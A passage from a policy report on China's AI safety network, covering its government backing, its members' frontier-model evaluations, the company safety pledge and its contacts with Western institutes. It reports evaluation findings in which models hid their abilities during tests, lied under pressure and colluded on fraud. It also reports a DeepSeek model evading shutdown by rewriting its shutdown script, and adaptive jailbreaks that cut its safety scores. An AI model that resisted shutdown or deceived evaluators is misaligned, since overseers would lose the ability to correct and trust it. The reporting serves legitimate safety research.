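Colville's article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, is milder and much better documented. He responds to Singer, Matt Sheehan and Jack Clark, who had all seen signs that Chinese and Western thinking on AI safety was growing closer. Colville calls this an "imagined convergence". His main example is the safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. He doesn't discuss the association, which reissued that pledge in the same month his article appeared.

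His evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for their models and update it at least monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standards.

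The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to protect traditional cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some and also commented on the government's work.

Colville shows that companies can sign a pledge on "AI safety" while the state enforces a very different idea of it. The pledge may still be sincere, because a company can test the same model for both political obedience and willingness to help with a biological weapon. Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and he thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek talks on catastrophic risk. But he warns foreigners not to assume that everyone means the same thing by "safety".

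Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), both fellows of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, are more concerned with competitive advantage. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, they argue that Chinese officials file large numbers of proposals with international standards bodies, sign regional agreements, and promote Chinese rules together with Chinese data centres and models. If a country adopts those rules, Chinese products already comply, while American companies have to build a special version, accept censorship or leave the market.

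They add that China gains diplomatically even if its engagement has been "more performative than substantive". This is probably the closest a Western think tank has come to the "front" charge, but it concerns Chinese AI diplomacy as a whole. They mention the Sanders panel and one member of the association, CAICT, whose safety benchmark has a category that covers "sensitive politics", but they do not mention the association itself. They do not recommend a boycott, because they want Washington to take part in multilateral AI governance and shape it. Wang (2026) raises a related objection in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. He argues that Beijing's proposals put sovereignty and state control first and offer little on rights.

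Seeking advantage is also fairly ordinary. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares China's AI diplomacy with the way the United States shaped internet governance, which reflected democratic values and also benefited Western companies. American politicians have also seen competitive uses for their own AI safety institute. In May 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role in understanding and predicting Chinese AI progress (committee press release, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025).

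Deception is a stronger charge, and it would need evidence that the people involved tell foreigners one thing and Chinese audiences another. The English-only website and the different word order in the association's two names are weak evidence of this. But Yao gave his starkest warning about AI in Shanghai in 2024, at a conference that was then almost entirely domestic, where he would have had little reason to voice a concern meant only for foreigners.

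### Cheap offers and what outsiders can check

Alvin Wang Graylin, a colleague of Triolo's at the Asia Society, sets out the sceptical case carefully, although he doesn't share it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he dismisses the idea that America has to race because China won't slow down. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, his Chinese contacts most often said they wanted Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear power. Others were willing to invest with Americans in AI infrastructure for developing countries.

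In Graylin's summary, sceptics argue that Beijing gives up little with each of these openings, while they matter a great deal for Washington. Taking a company off a list gives away real capability in return for goodwill. China's safety agenda centres on information control, so joint work on "safety" could make Chinese content rules look respectable. The new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, had just founded, could spread Chinese standards under a multilateral label. Beijing may also be preparing to restrict exports of its own AI models while it condemns American restrictions.

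What Graylin heard in Shanghai supports part of this argument. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. The leading AI companies generally treated safety as a compliance matter. They paid relatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse and gave loss of control hardly any priority, though some safety institutions were taking it more seriously. Triolo left the same conference more hopeful that the old emphasis on social stability was starting to change.

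If Graylin is right about the companies, the association's founders represent China on a subject that most Chinese developers aren't working on. A foreign institute could then talk productively with Xue or Zeng and still learn very little about what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do.

Graylin replies that the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He thinks that whether an arrangement improves on the present situation and creates a new "verification surface", meaning something that outsiders can check, matters more than whether Beijing has to give anything up. He gives three examples: a trial in which Washington takes a company off a list on certain conditions, a shared vocabulary for AI incidents, and a set of safety tests that both countries recognise. As a precedent, he cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed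 on rules to keep their navies from dangerous encounters, although both expected to remain adversaries.

The principle is stronger than some of the examples. Anyone can run an agreed test on a Chinese model that is free to download, but not on one that a company keeps private. People learn nothing from a shared vocabulary until someone uses it to report an incident. Putting a company back on a US government list doesn't recover technology the company has already received.

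Graylin's test is for Chinese offers in general, but it is easy to apply to the association. The company pledge that the association reissued in 2025 required almost nothing of Beijing. Still, it gave outsiders a list of names and promises, which let Singer, Elmgren and Guest notice DeepSeek's discouraging absence from the second round. The association's call for "early warning thresholds" gives outsiders much less to check, because it sets no actual level.

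### Whether a representative can be a useful channel

Singer and colleagues think a clear "docking point" for foreign institutes could help even if the association adds no new capacity. In 2024, a foreign official who wanted to discuss a dangerous model with China had to guess which of several rival bodies represented the country. In AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest called the association "an authoritative formal channel", though they called the opportunity uncertain.

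However, a channel has to carry information in both directions. As a representative, Xue can explain the Chinese position in London with little help, but to make a British warning count in Beijing, he has to reach officials and companies that the association doesn't control. For Singer, Elmgren and Guest, the real test of the association's influence is therefore whether it can help move China from talking about frontier risks to reducing them.

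A delegate whose job is to present China as a responsible power is also unlikely to volunteer that a leading Chinese model has failed a safety test. Western institutes would probably learn more if they also dealt directly with the laboratories that do the testing, as Singapore did with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence before June 2025.

If Beijing mainly wanted the association as a showpiece, it now has a larger one in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has a headquarters in Shanghai and Xi's public support. That may leave the association with the narrower job of talking to Western institutes whose governments have stayed out of the new organization. It could do this job with less ceremony, or it could lose the attention of officials.

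The weak point may also be on the American side. Graylin's Chinese contacts doubted that Washington would honour an agreement, and he thinks the United States lacks both a body that could carry out a technical arrangement and a political coalition that would sustain one. In April 2026 the appearance of two Chinese scientists by video link drew criticism from the Treasury Secretary.

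## Who stands behind the association and what it can commit to

Nearly all the public evidence about the association's official backing is evidence that the Chinese government approves of it, not that it can speak for the government. This matters whether the association is seen as a partner or as a diplomatic front, because a partner with no backing in Beijing can't deliver much, and a front without authority to speak for the government would be rather weak.

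### From a former diplomat's word to an official's

Fu Ying, a former vice minister, said in Paris that the association had government support, but she didn't name a ministry. Two days later the Institute for AI International Governance repeated the claim in its report on the launch. According to the report, Xue Lan told the audience that the association would help implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Foreign Ministry published in 2023. That linked the association to an official policy, but Xue didn't say who in government had approved the association.

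No serving official had publicly confirmed any of this. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found the founders' claim credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the agency that plans China's economy.

The next month, Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, spoke at a session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference, calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Concordia works closely with Shanghai AI Lab, a member of the association, but the organisers released a full recording, so others could check what Huo said.

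Huo, in wording close to Fu's, said that the institutions founded the association and the government supported them, but he did not say which part of the government. The conference setting was perhaps stronger evidence of government support than his statement. The association organised one of only two plenary sessions that year, and Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to give that role to a group they had not approved. Yet in October, AI Frontiers took Huo's statement into account and still described the association's relationship with the government as ambiguous.

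### Nine bodies with a share of AI policy

In a footnote to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes the most specific claim about who supervises the association. He writes that it is not formally part of the government but that he and others "were told that it is under the NDRC". He doesn't say who told them. He also warns that parts of his article are informed speculation, because outsiders find it very hard to follow turf wars in the Chinese bureaucracy.

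Sheehan's account of the association's origins helps explain the uncertainty. He writes that in 2024 foreign policy contacts told China it would need a safety institute to be considered for an invitation to San Francisco. The bureaucracy debated the idea through late summer and autumn, and he heard that different parts of it competed to own the new body.

There were many possible owners. The table combines Sheehan's description of who does what with the one in Asia Society's June 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

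| Body | Its part in AI policy | Publicly known link to the association |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules, including registration and testing before release | None known; TC260, the standards committee that works under it, is not a member |
| NDRC | Coordinates AI policy between ministries; plans computing infrastructure | Huo's statement and what Sheehan heard |
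| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses and technical standards | Oversees two members, CAICT and CCID |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and advises leaders on long-term science policy | Xue chaired one of its advisory bodies |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy | Draws on Xue's institute for expertise; Fu is a former vice minister |
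| Ministry of Public Security | Enforces network security and investigates cybercrime | None known |
| Ministry of State Security | Covers intelligence and takes part in testing for cyber weaknesses | None known |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls and trade policy | None known |
| People's Liberation Army | Tracks and develops military uses | None known |

The industry ministry has the clearest institutional ties to the association. It oversees two of the eight members, and the director of one of its AI laboratories spoke at the Paris launch. But this doesn't mean the ministry supervises the association. The best guess is that the NDRC does, based on one official's speech and some private conversations.

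If the guess is right, the association has a powerful patron in the NDRC. According to Sheehan, China's leaders gave the commission the job of coordinating AI policy after ChatGPT's release showed how far China had fallen behind. They never announced this, and he can't tell how well the coordination works. The commission is also well connected. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's economic talks with the United States, used to run it, and one of his protégés runs it now.

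The NDRC would also be an odd sponsor for a body concerned with catastrophic risk. The Asia Society briefing describes it as a mostly non-technical agency that concentrates on data centres and industrial policy rather than the safety of frontier models. If it sponsored the association, a warning about a dangerous model would go first to officials whose main interest in AI is growth. Those officials are also increasingly interested in foreign cooperation. In July 2026 the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for cooperation on AI, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Lexiscn's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists "collaboration on AI safety governance" as one of the plan's eight initiatives. The plan makes the NDRC a more plausible sponsor, but does not prove that the commission gives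 the association instructions.

### Staff and money

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues put the British institute's annual budget at £50 million and its full-time staff at more than 100. They found no separate budget, staff or research teams for the association, whose address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. They suggested that Yao, Xue and Fu could form part of a secretariat if anyone created one, but all three have other demanding jobs, and a secretariat mostly needs people without such commitments.

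The comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese side, because the eight members have their own researchers and money, and a network may need only a small central office. But the British money pays for people whose job is to follow up after a meeting. If a foreign institute and the association agreed to run a test by a certain date, a member institution would have to find the staff, and it would answer to its own superiors.

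In October 2025, AI Frontiers again reported that the association had no dedicated staff or budget. Its website, cnaisi.cn, still had no Chinese version. This is a minor detail, but a body that expected to instruct Chinese companies or advise Chinese officials would probably want one.

The association was more active in 2026, though it is hard to find anyone who works for it. The Tsinghua institute I-AIIG (2026) reported that "experts from" the association joined a March meeting with a foreign research group. The notice names an engineer from CAICT and several Tsinghua academics, but lists nobody's affiliation as the association.

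In July the association organised a closed-door discussion at the World AI Conference. The Institute for AI International Governance called the association a "collaborative network" that represents China, and said it would continue to advance research on evaluating frontier AI. Research goes beyond the representative role that Xue described in Paris. But the speakers presented work from their home institutions, such as Yao's team at Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. The institute's account does not mention a director, secretariat, budget or supervising ministry. One topic that evening was the role of AI safety research institutions, so the hosts may not have settled the association's role themselves.

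### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society briefing describes this as one case of a wider "expertise-authority gap". In both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing advanced models often have no power over those models, and the agencies that have that power often lack specialists who can judge what a model can do. Even when two presidents agree to talk about AI safety, as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did in Beijing in May 2026, they may have nobody to send who can both understand a test result and act on it.

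The best example on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. According to the briefing, it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, but those agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't license a model or stop its release.

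Its political position was also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. Since the centre needs permission to publish its findings, it is in no position to promise them to Beijing.

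That order partly combined expertise with authority. It put national security agencies in charge of a classified test of models' cyber abilities, with CAISI's help, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation was still voluntary, and the test left out most risks other than cyberattacks.

The gap has exceptions, and the briefing gives one. Since April 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment. They had specialists and security powers long before chatbots became a concern. Testing for biological weapons risks or loss of control would be harder, since no single agency has the same history with them.

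The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a model off the market, but it has mostly tested for politically sensitive content. Several of the association's members can test for more dangerous abilities but can't tell a company what to do with the results. The briefing concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI.

Sheehan describes the CAC somewhat differently. It already has a working system of compulsory pre-release tests, and over the past two years or so the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity centre, published a second version of their AI safety framework, with a significant focus on extreme risks such as loss of control. TC260 has since set up an AI safety working group that is turning the framework into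 technical standards. The government issued a third version in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

If Sheehan is right, the regulator may gain expertise before the association gains authority. Other official work suggests the same. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. They were concerned about data leaks and hallucinations, among other problems. These are fairly ordinary faults, but a state benchmark could later cover worse ones. China's system for controlling AI risks is clearly unfinished. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive one set up swiftly.

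The association is in a weaker position than CAISI. Neither has authority, but CAISI has its own expertise, while the association relies on that of its members. The Asia Society briefing says that official counterparts could be hard to name because CAISI is an agency and the association is a network. It expresses hope that talks with Washington will push China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of the association's members and give that group real power. This would give foreign institutes a better partner, but it is not obvious what purpose the association would then serve.

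The briefing still advises the United States to seek out the association's experts. It says that none of them can formally negotiate for China, but that they are the most likely source of the technical knowledge and personal trust that official talks will need. This is a good reason to meet Yao or Xue, though it would be almost as strong without the association.

### What the association can promise

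For now the association can promise to attend a meeting, explain the Chinese position and introduce a foreign institute to the right laboratory. A member can go further and agree to share a testing method or run a joint exercise. Neither can promise that a Chinese company will hold back a dangerous model, or that a regulator will act on a British or American warning.

The company pledge that the association reissued in July 2025 is the closest it has come to a commitment about anyone's conduct, but CAICT and its industry alliance run the website that records the signatories. Concordia AI found 43 short descriptions of how companies were carrying out the pledge. They were fairly generic and contained little detail about any one company.

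Singer and colleagues describe the association's official status as deliberately ambiguous. This has some advantages, because an expert who is not quite an official can discuss a frightening possibility without committing the government to a view, and the government can listen without conceding anything. But foreign participants can't easily tell whether Xue is giving his own opinion, his institute's or the government's.

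A public statement naming the lead ministry would remove much of this doubt, and the choice of ministry would matter. The NDRC could carry a message to senior leaders, and the CAC could change what companies have to test. The Foreign Ministry could do neither on its own. A secretariat with named staff would mean less politically, but foreign institutes would know whom to call when a test went wrong. It would be better still if the CAC acted on a warning that reached China through the association.

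A seat in official talks would be the clearest sign that Beijing lets the association speak for it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue of the new series took place within the September trade talks, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to CCTV News (2026). Sheehan, who had expected He Lifeng to lead, recommends a ministry or regulator as the best counterpart for each subject and does not recommend the association for any of them. The Asia Society briefing suggests watching for Zeng Yi on the Chinese team, but Zeng also directs Beijing-AISI, so his presence would not show which organisation he was representing.

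## What safety testing its member institutions do

Even without staff or authority, the association could be worth talking to because at least one member, Shanghai AI Lab, has technical work to share. The lab builds large AI models and also tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it published a method for managing severe risks from AI, with the results of trying it on 18 models.

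Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that does not belong to the association, co-wrote the method, and its staff contributed to the tests. Its newsletters supply much of the English-language record on Chinese AI safety, but on this subject it is sometimes reporting on its own work.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a guideline for companies that develop general-purpose models. It covers six stages, from identifying risks to governing how a company handles them. Its thresholds matter most here, because the association had called for early warning thresholds in Paris without proposing any, and five months later one of its members proposed some.

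A red line is an outcome that no developer should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario in which a model could help cause that outcome. To draw the lines, the researchers consider where people would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and what the model can do. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the report on the 18 models, describes cyberattackers ranging from criminals who want to automate cheap attacks to state-backed groups working from computers cut off from the internet. The same hacking skill is more dangerous in some of these settings than others.

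Test results put each model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can release a green-zone model and keep monitoring it, while a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk comes down. Companies don't have to follow the guidelines, so a red result would not by itself stop development or release.

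The yellow zone is awkward for the many Chinese developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a model. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer can no longer control it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) address this problem for Concordia and Z.AI, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They point out that many steps in the framework's second version assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. They therefore want developers of open-weight models to set lower warning levels and test against them before release.

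### What the lab found

Nine of the 18 models came from American companies, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one from the French company Mistral. None crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the study in February under the same title, with 13 newer models and new experiments on five of the seven risks.

| Risk | What the researchers tested | Result in July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
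|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out attacks without help | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 new attack scenarios; models still failed at tasks that needed long planning |
| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; knowledge of hazards; refusing dangerous requests | Most models may be in the yellow zone | No new experiments |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive; a new training method cut opinion shifts by up to 62% |
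| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; hiding abilities during tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Flawed training data made models dishonest on other subjects, even at 1–5% of the total |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goals while pursuing others | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools; safety reminders gave only superficial protection |
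| Self-replication | Copying itself to another machine without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | A scenario with scarce resources and a threat of termination |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on fraud | No zone assigned | No new experiments |

The least reassuring result was on biological and chemical risks, where the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had passed the early warning point. They said they would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen. They also found that newer models' safety scores were gradually falling in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

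For the hacking puzzles, the researchers gave each model a computer with security tools and an internet connection, and asked it to break into another system and retrieve a hidden string of text. They took forty professional-level tasks of this kind from an existing benchmark. Solving them doesn't prove that a model could attack a real company, but it takes many of the same skills.

Models have improved much since these tests, so the green results may not apply to current models. Concordia AI also runs a separate monitor of frontier models. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had reported better safeguards against misuse but little progress on loss of control.

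### How comparable the tests are

The lab ran two benchmarks in Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which is good news for a British or American institute. Both benchmarks measure how well models work as agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On one of them, a set of 165 practical questions called GAIA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2% when allowed five attempts at each question, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3%. The lab used its own platform, OpenCompass, for most other tests of general ability.

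The International Network had already found that small differences in how teams run a test can change the result. Shared software removes some of those differences, so the lab's use of Inspect shows that the two sides could compare methods fairly easily. It does not show that they had done so, because Inspect is open-source and the lab could use it without any contact with the British institute.

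Some of the lab's figures would be harder to compare. It gave each model an overall capability score, and to do this it rescaled the result on each benchmark:

(model's result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

The best model tested scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The researchers averaged these scores, giving equal weight to general ability and to tests specific to each risk. If they had added one much stronger model, the other models' scores would have fallen even though their abilities were the same. A foreign institute would therefore need the original results.

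Discussing the study in issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that safety concerns and results "seem similar across the two countries" despite their different political systems and cultures. His headline, "China cares about the same safety risks as us", was broader.

The study supports the first statement better than the second. Shanghai AI Lab tested risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already described, often with Western benchmarks, so some of the similarity comes from using the same methods. Shared methods are useful for exchanging test results. The study offers much less evidence about Chinese regulators, whose official risk list starts with political content, or about the companies, which Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts said mostly treated safety as a compliance matter.

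Singer, Elmgren and Guest, in AI Frontiers, called the study a significant step forward because Chinese researchers had done little work on strategic deception or on AI's role in spreading weapons of mass destruction. They still considered Chinese evaluation work far less mature than American and British work.

### Testing beyond Shanghai AI Lab

CAICT, which serves both Chinese regulators and Chinese industry, runs a testing platform called Fangsheng. According to IAPS, the platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also seems to check whether a model asks for rights for itself. A CAICT report on the platform cited Geoffrey Hinton's worry that AI could take over.

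Credit is harder to assign for *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another set of tests, which came from a group led by Zeng Yi. Most of the group's researchers list an affiliation with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which belongs to the association, but all of them except one or two also list Beijing-AISI, which doesn't. A foreign institute interested in this work could contact Zeng directly and would gain little by asking which of the two bodies he represented.

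Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit of a leading Chinese model. It tested the model for dangerous abilities in five areas, including cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the work. Concordia says that they agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results, and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

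The report included both favorable and unfavorable results for DeepSeek's model. The model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best closed and open-weight models and could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself, but it beat human baselines on some biological tests. When attackers kept adapting their attempts to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra guardrails around the model recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them.

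In some tests the model could avoid being shut down by rewriting the shutdown script. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia warns against reading too much into this, because the model often showed signs of knowing that it was in a test. Concordia published an open-weight framework with Z.AI the same month, and three people worked on both documents. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the framework because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. But users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, so if guardrails really do reduce this behaviour by more than two-thirds, the test result seems relevant to that decision.

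DeepSeek paid Concordia for the assessment, which compared DeepSeek's model with one from Z.AI, Concordia's partner on the framework. There is no sign that these commercial ties affected the results, and outside evidence supports Concordia's wider work. Its monitor compares 47 frontier models, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* found that its ranking matched separate work on safeguards by FAR.AI, a Western research group. In both, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break and Chinese models the easiest. Concordia published this unflattering result in Chinese and English, apparently without difficulty.

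### What the companies promised

The company pledge of December 2024 is the other part of the members' safety work that foreigners often cite. Its 17 signatories also included Baidu and Huawei, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents.

When the association reissued the pledge in July 2025, the first five promises stayed the same. Companies would:

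1. set up safety teams, manage risks throughout a model's life and take suitable precautions when releasing open-source models
2. test models before releasing or updating them, including by having experts attack them
3. protect training data and users' data
4. secure the software and hardware that their AI systems run on
5. tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks they may carry

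These promises are sensible, but they leave companies a lot of discretion. Each company chooses its own "risk baselines", and no clause obliges it to hold back a model that fails a test. For large models, the second promise gives priority to general abilities and to performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law, so a company could meet it without testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

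The revised sixth promise addresses that question a little more directly. The original was about advancing frontier safety research. The new one added preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing possible misuse more closely in "high-risk scenarios", but defined neither phrase. According to Concordia AI, it also dropped the original's references to AI agents and embodied AI (systems such as robots). This was an odd omission, since agents were quickly becoming more capable.

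At the same session, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned specifically about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT led the work on the pledge, but none of those words appear in it. Companies may have preferred the vaguer wording, or the drafters may have wanted a text that any company could sign.

The seventh promise, which was new, committed companies to join global discussions of AI safety and share good practice in identifying and reducing risks. It also covered public education and skills training, so a company could claim progress without sharing anything with a foreign institute.

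#### Whether DeepSeek backed the revision

Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. Concordia AI, however, found that the pledge's website listed DeepSeek among the original 17 companies, which five more had since joined. The newcomers were Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Most of them make phones, telecoms equipment or security products, and none is known mainly for frontier models.

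CAICT's announcement, reposted by the Chinese security site Secrss, may explain the conflict. It presents the new text as an initiative of the association's members. CAICT released the text with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab, CCID and other institutions, and the announcement lists no companies. Yet it says that CAICT will work with the "signing companies" to carry out the new version, as though the existing signatories had already agreed to it.

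The most likely explanation for DeepSeek's absence from the second round is that it remained a signatory of the 2024 pledge and nobody published a separate record of its view on the new clauses. The absence is therefore weaker evidence of backsliding than it first appears. It would also be wrong to say that DeepSeek had promised to take part in international safety talks.

#### Evidence that companies complied

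CAICT began collecting the summaries on the pledge's website in March 2025. They are generic, so they are poor evidence of what any one company did. CAICT also promised to promote the revised pledge through disclosure, testing and verification. Test results for each company would be much better evidence, especially if CAICT also published the failures.

By late 2026, Concordia AI had reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department, that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and that the developer of the Kimi models had curbed their use for cyberattacks. These steps and DeepSeek's decision to pay for an outside assessment are roughly the kind of conduct that the pledge describes.

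It is hard to credit the pledge for this testing because the companies also had to satisfy regulators, reassure foreign customers and respond to models that had become far more capable since 2024. DeepSeek's assessment doesn't show whether the company keeps its promise to test before release, because Concordia published it in late November and the "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from August.

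### Whether the members divide the work

Paul Triolo argues that foreigners who kept looking for a single Chinese institute were asking the wrong question, and his argument depends heavily on this technical work. Writing with Graylin and colleagues in August 2026, he described Shanghai AI Lab as perhaps China's most technically capable institution for evaluating frontier models, because it also trains them. Its engineers can study a model's structure, earlier versions and internal activity, and they learn how safety training changes what a model can do. These things are harder to learn by only sending questions to a finished model.

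He sees a division of labour between Shanghai and Beijing, in which Tsinghua works on international evaluation standards and ways to grade how developed a company's safety practices are. Zeng's group concentrates on risks, including those from autonomous agents and of existential catastrophe.

The published work shows some specialisation but also a good deal of overlap, with no clear sign that anyone assigns tasks. The framework that sets red and yellow lines came from Shanghai, with help from a Beijing organisation outside the association. Zeng's group in Beijing built its own benchmark, and CAICT runs another testing platform. Triolo may be right that a country can do this work without one central institute, but to show that the members divide it among themselves, he would need an example of one member asking another to run a test.

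Shanghai AI Lab's insider knowledge is also less useful when it tests another developer's model. In the 18-model study, the researchers ran most of the open-weight models on their own machines. For closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they used the same online services as ordinary customers. Concordia had the same kind of outside access when it tested DeepSeek's model. Such external tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but Triolo considers them insufficient on their own.

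Triolo points out that the lab, which might evaluate its competitors, is itself a frontier developer, a state-supported research institution and a commercial operation. He found little public evidence that it could legally require Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek to hand over closed models before release, or that its findings automatically affected a regulator's decision. A rival would have an obvious reason to refuse a request for its model's internal details.

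Shanghai AI Lab makes the InternLM family of models, but none of them is among the 18 models tested in the July 2025 study or the 13 in the February 2026 study. Leaving them out spared the lab from grading its own work, but foreign readers cannot learn from either study how the lab's models would have scored.

The British and American institutes can't compel companies either, but the American one has voluntary agreements with leading developers. Triolo mentions no similar agreement between Shanghai AI Lab and its Chinese rivals. Such an agreement would improve the lab's standing as an evaluator more than another benchmark would.

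The lab's work could also gain force through official standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety group at the standards committee TC260, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT's Wei Kai is one of the vice-chairs, alongside people from cybersecurity and police research bodies. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Two of the association's members therefore help write the standards, but through a committee outside the association.

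TC260's broader AI safety framework, updated in September 2026, is not binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster that it was guidance, but that regulators could still judge companies against it (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ["AI safety governance, upgraded again"], 2026). If TC260 turned the lab's yellow lines into a standard and the internet regulator then applied it, Chinese developers would have a strong reason to take the tests seriously. Zhou would also be helping to write rules for both his own lab's models and its competitors' models.

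## Contacts with Western institutes and governments since the launch

The association's publicly recorded contacts with Western institutes and governments are almost all meetings. No joint test with a Western institute, or agreement to run one, has come to light. Institutes don't announce every conversation, so there may have been private exchanges. A joint test would not be technically hard to start, because Shanghai AI Lab already uses the British institute's testing software.

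The contacts included public events, expert meetings and talks between governments. The table also lists the Chinese participants, because the association's leaders and members have many foreign contacts of their own.

| Date | Meeting | Kind | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | UK–China AI dialogue, Beijing | Government talks | Foreign Ministry and four other government bodies |
| 22–25 July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Shanghai | Expert meeting | Yao, Xue, Fu and others |
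| 26 July 2025 | Plenary session at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | Public event | **The association**, as organiser |
| July 2025 | Workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, Shanghai | Expert meeting | Concordia AI and two Tsinghua centres, as co-hosts |
| 15–16 November 2025 | China–US dialogue on AI and security, Dubai | Expert meeting | Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) |
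| March 2026 | Meeting with a foreign research group | Expert meeting | Xue's Tsinghua institute, with experts from **the association** |
| 20 May 2026 | UK–China AI dialogue, Beijing | Government talks | The same five bodies as in 2025 |
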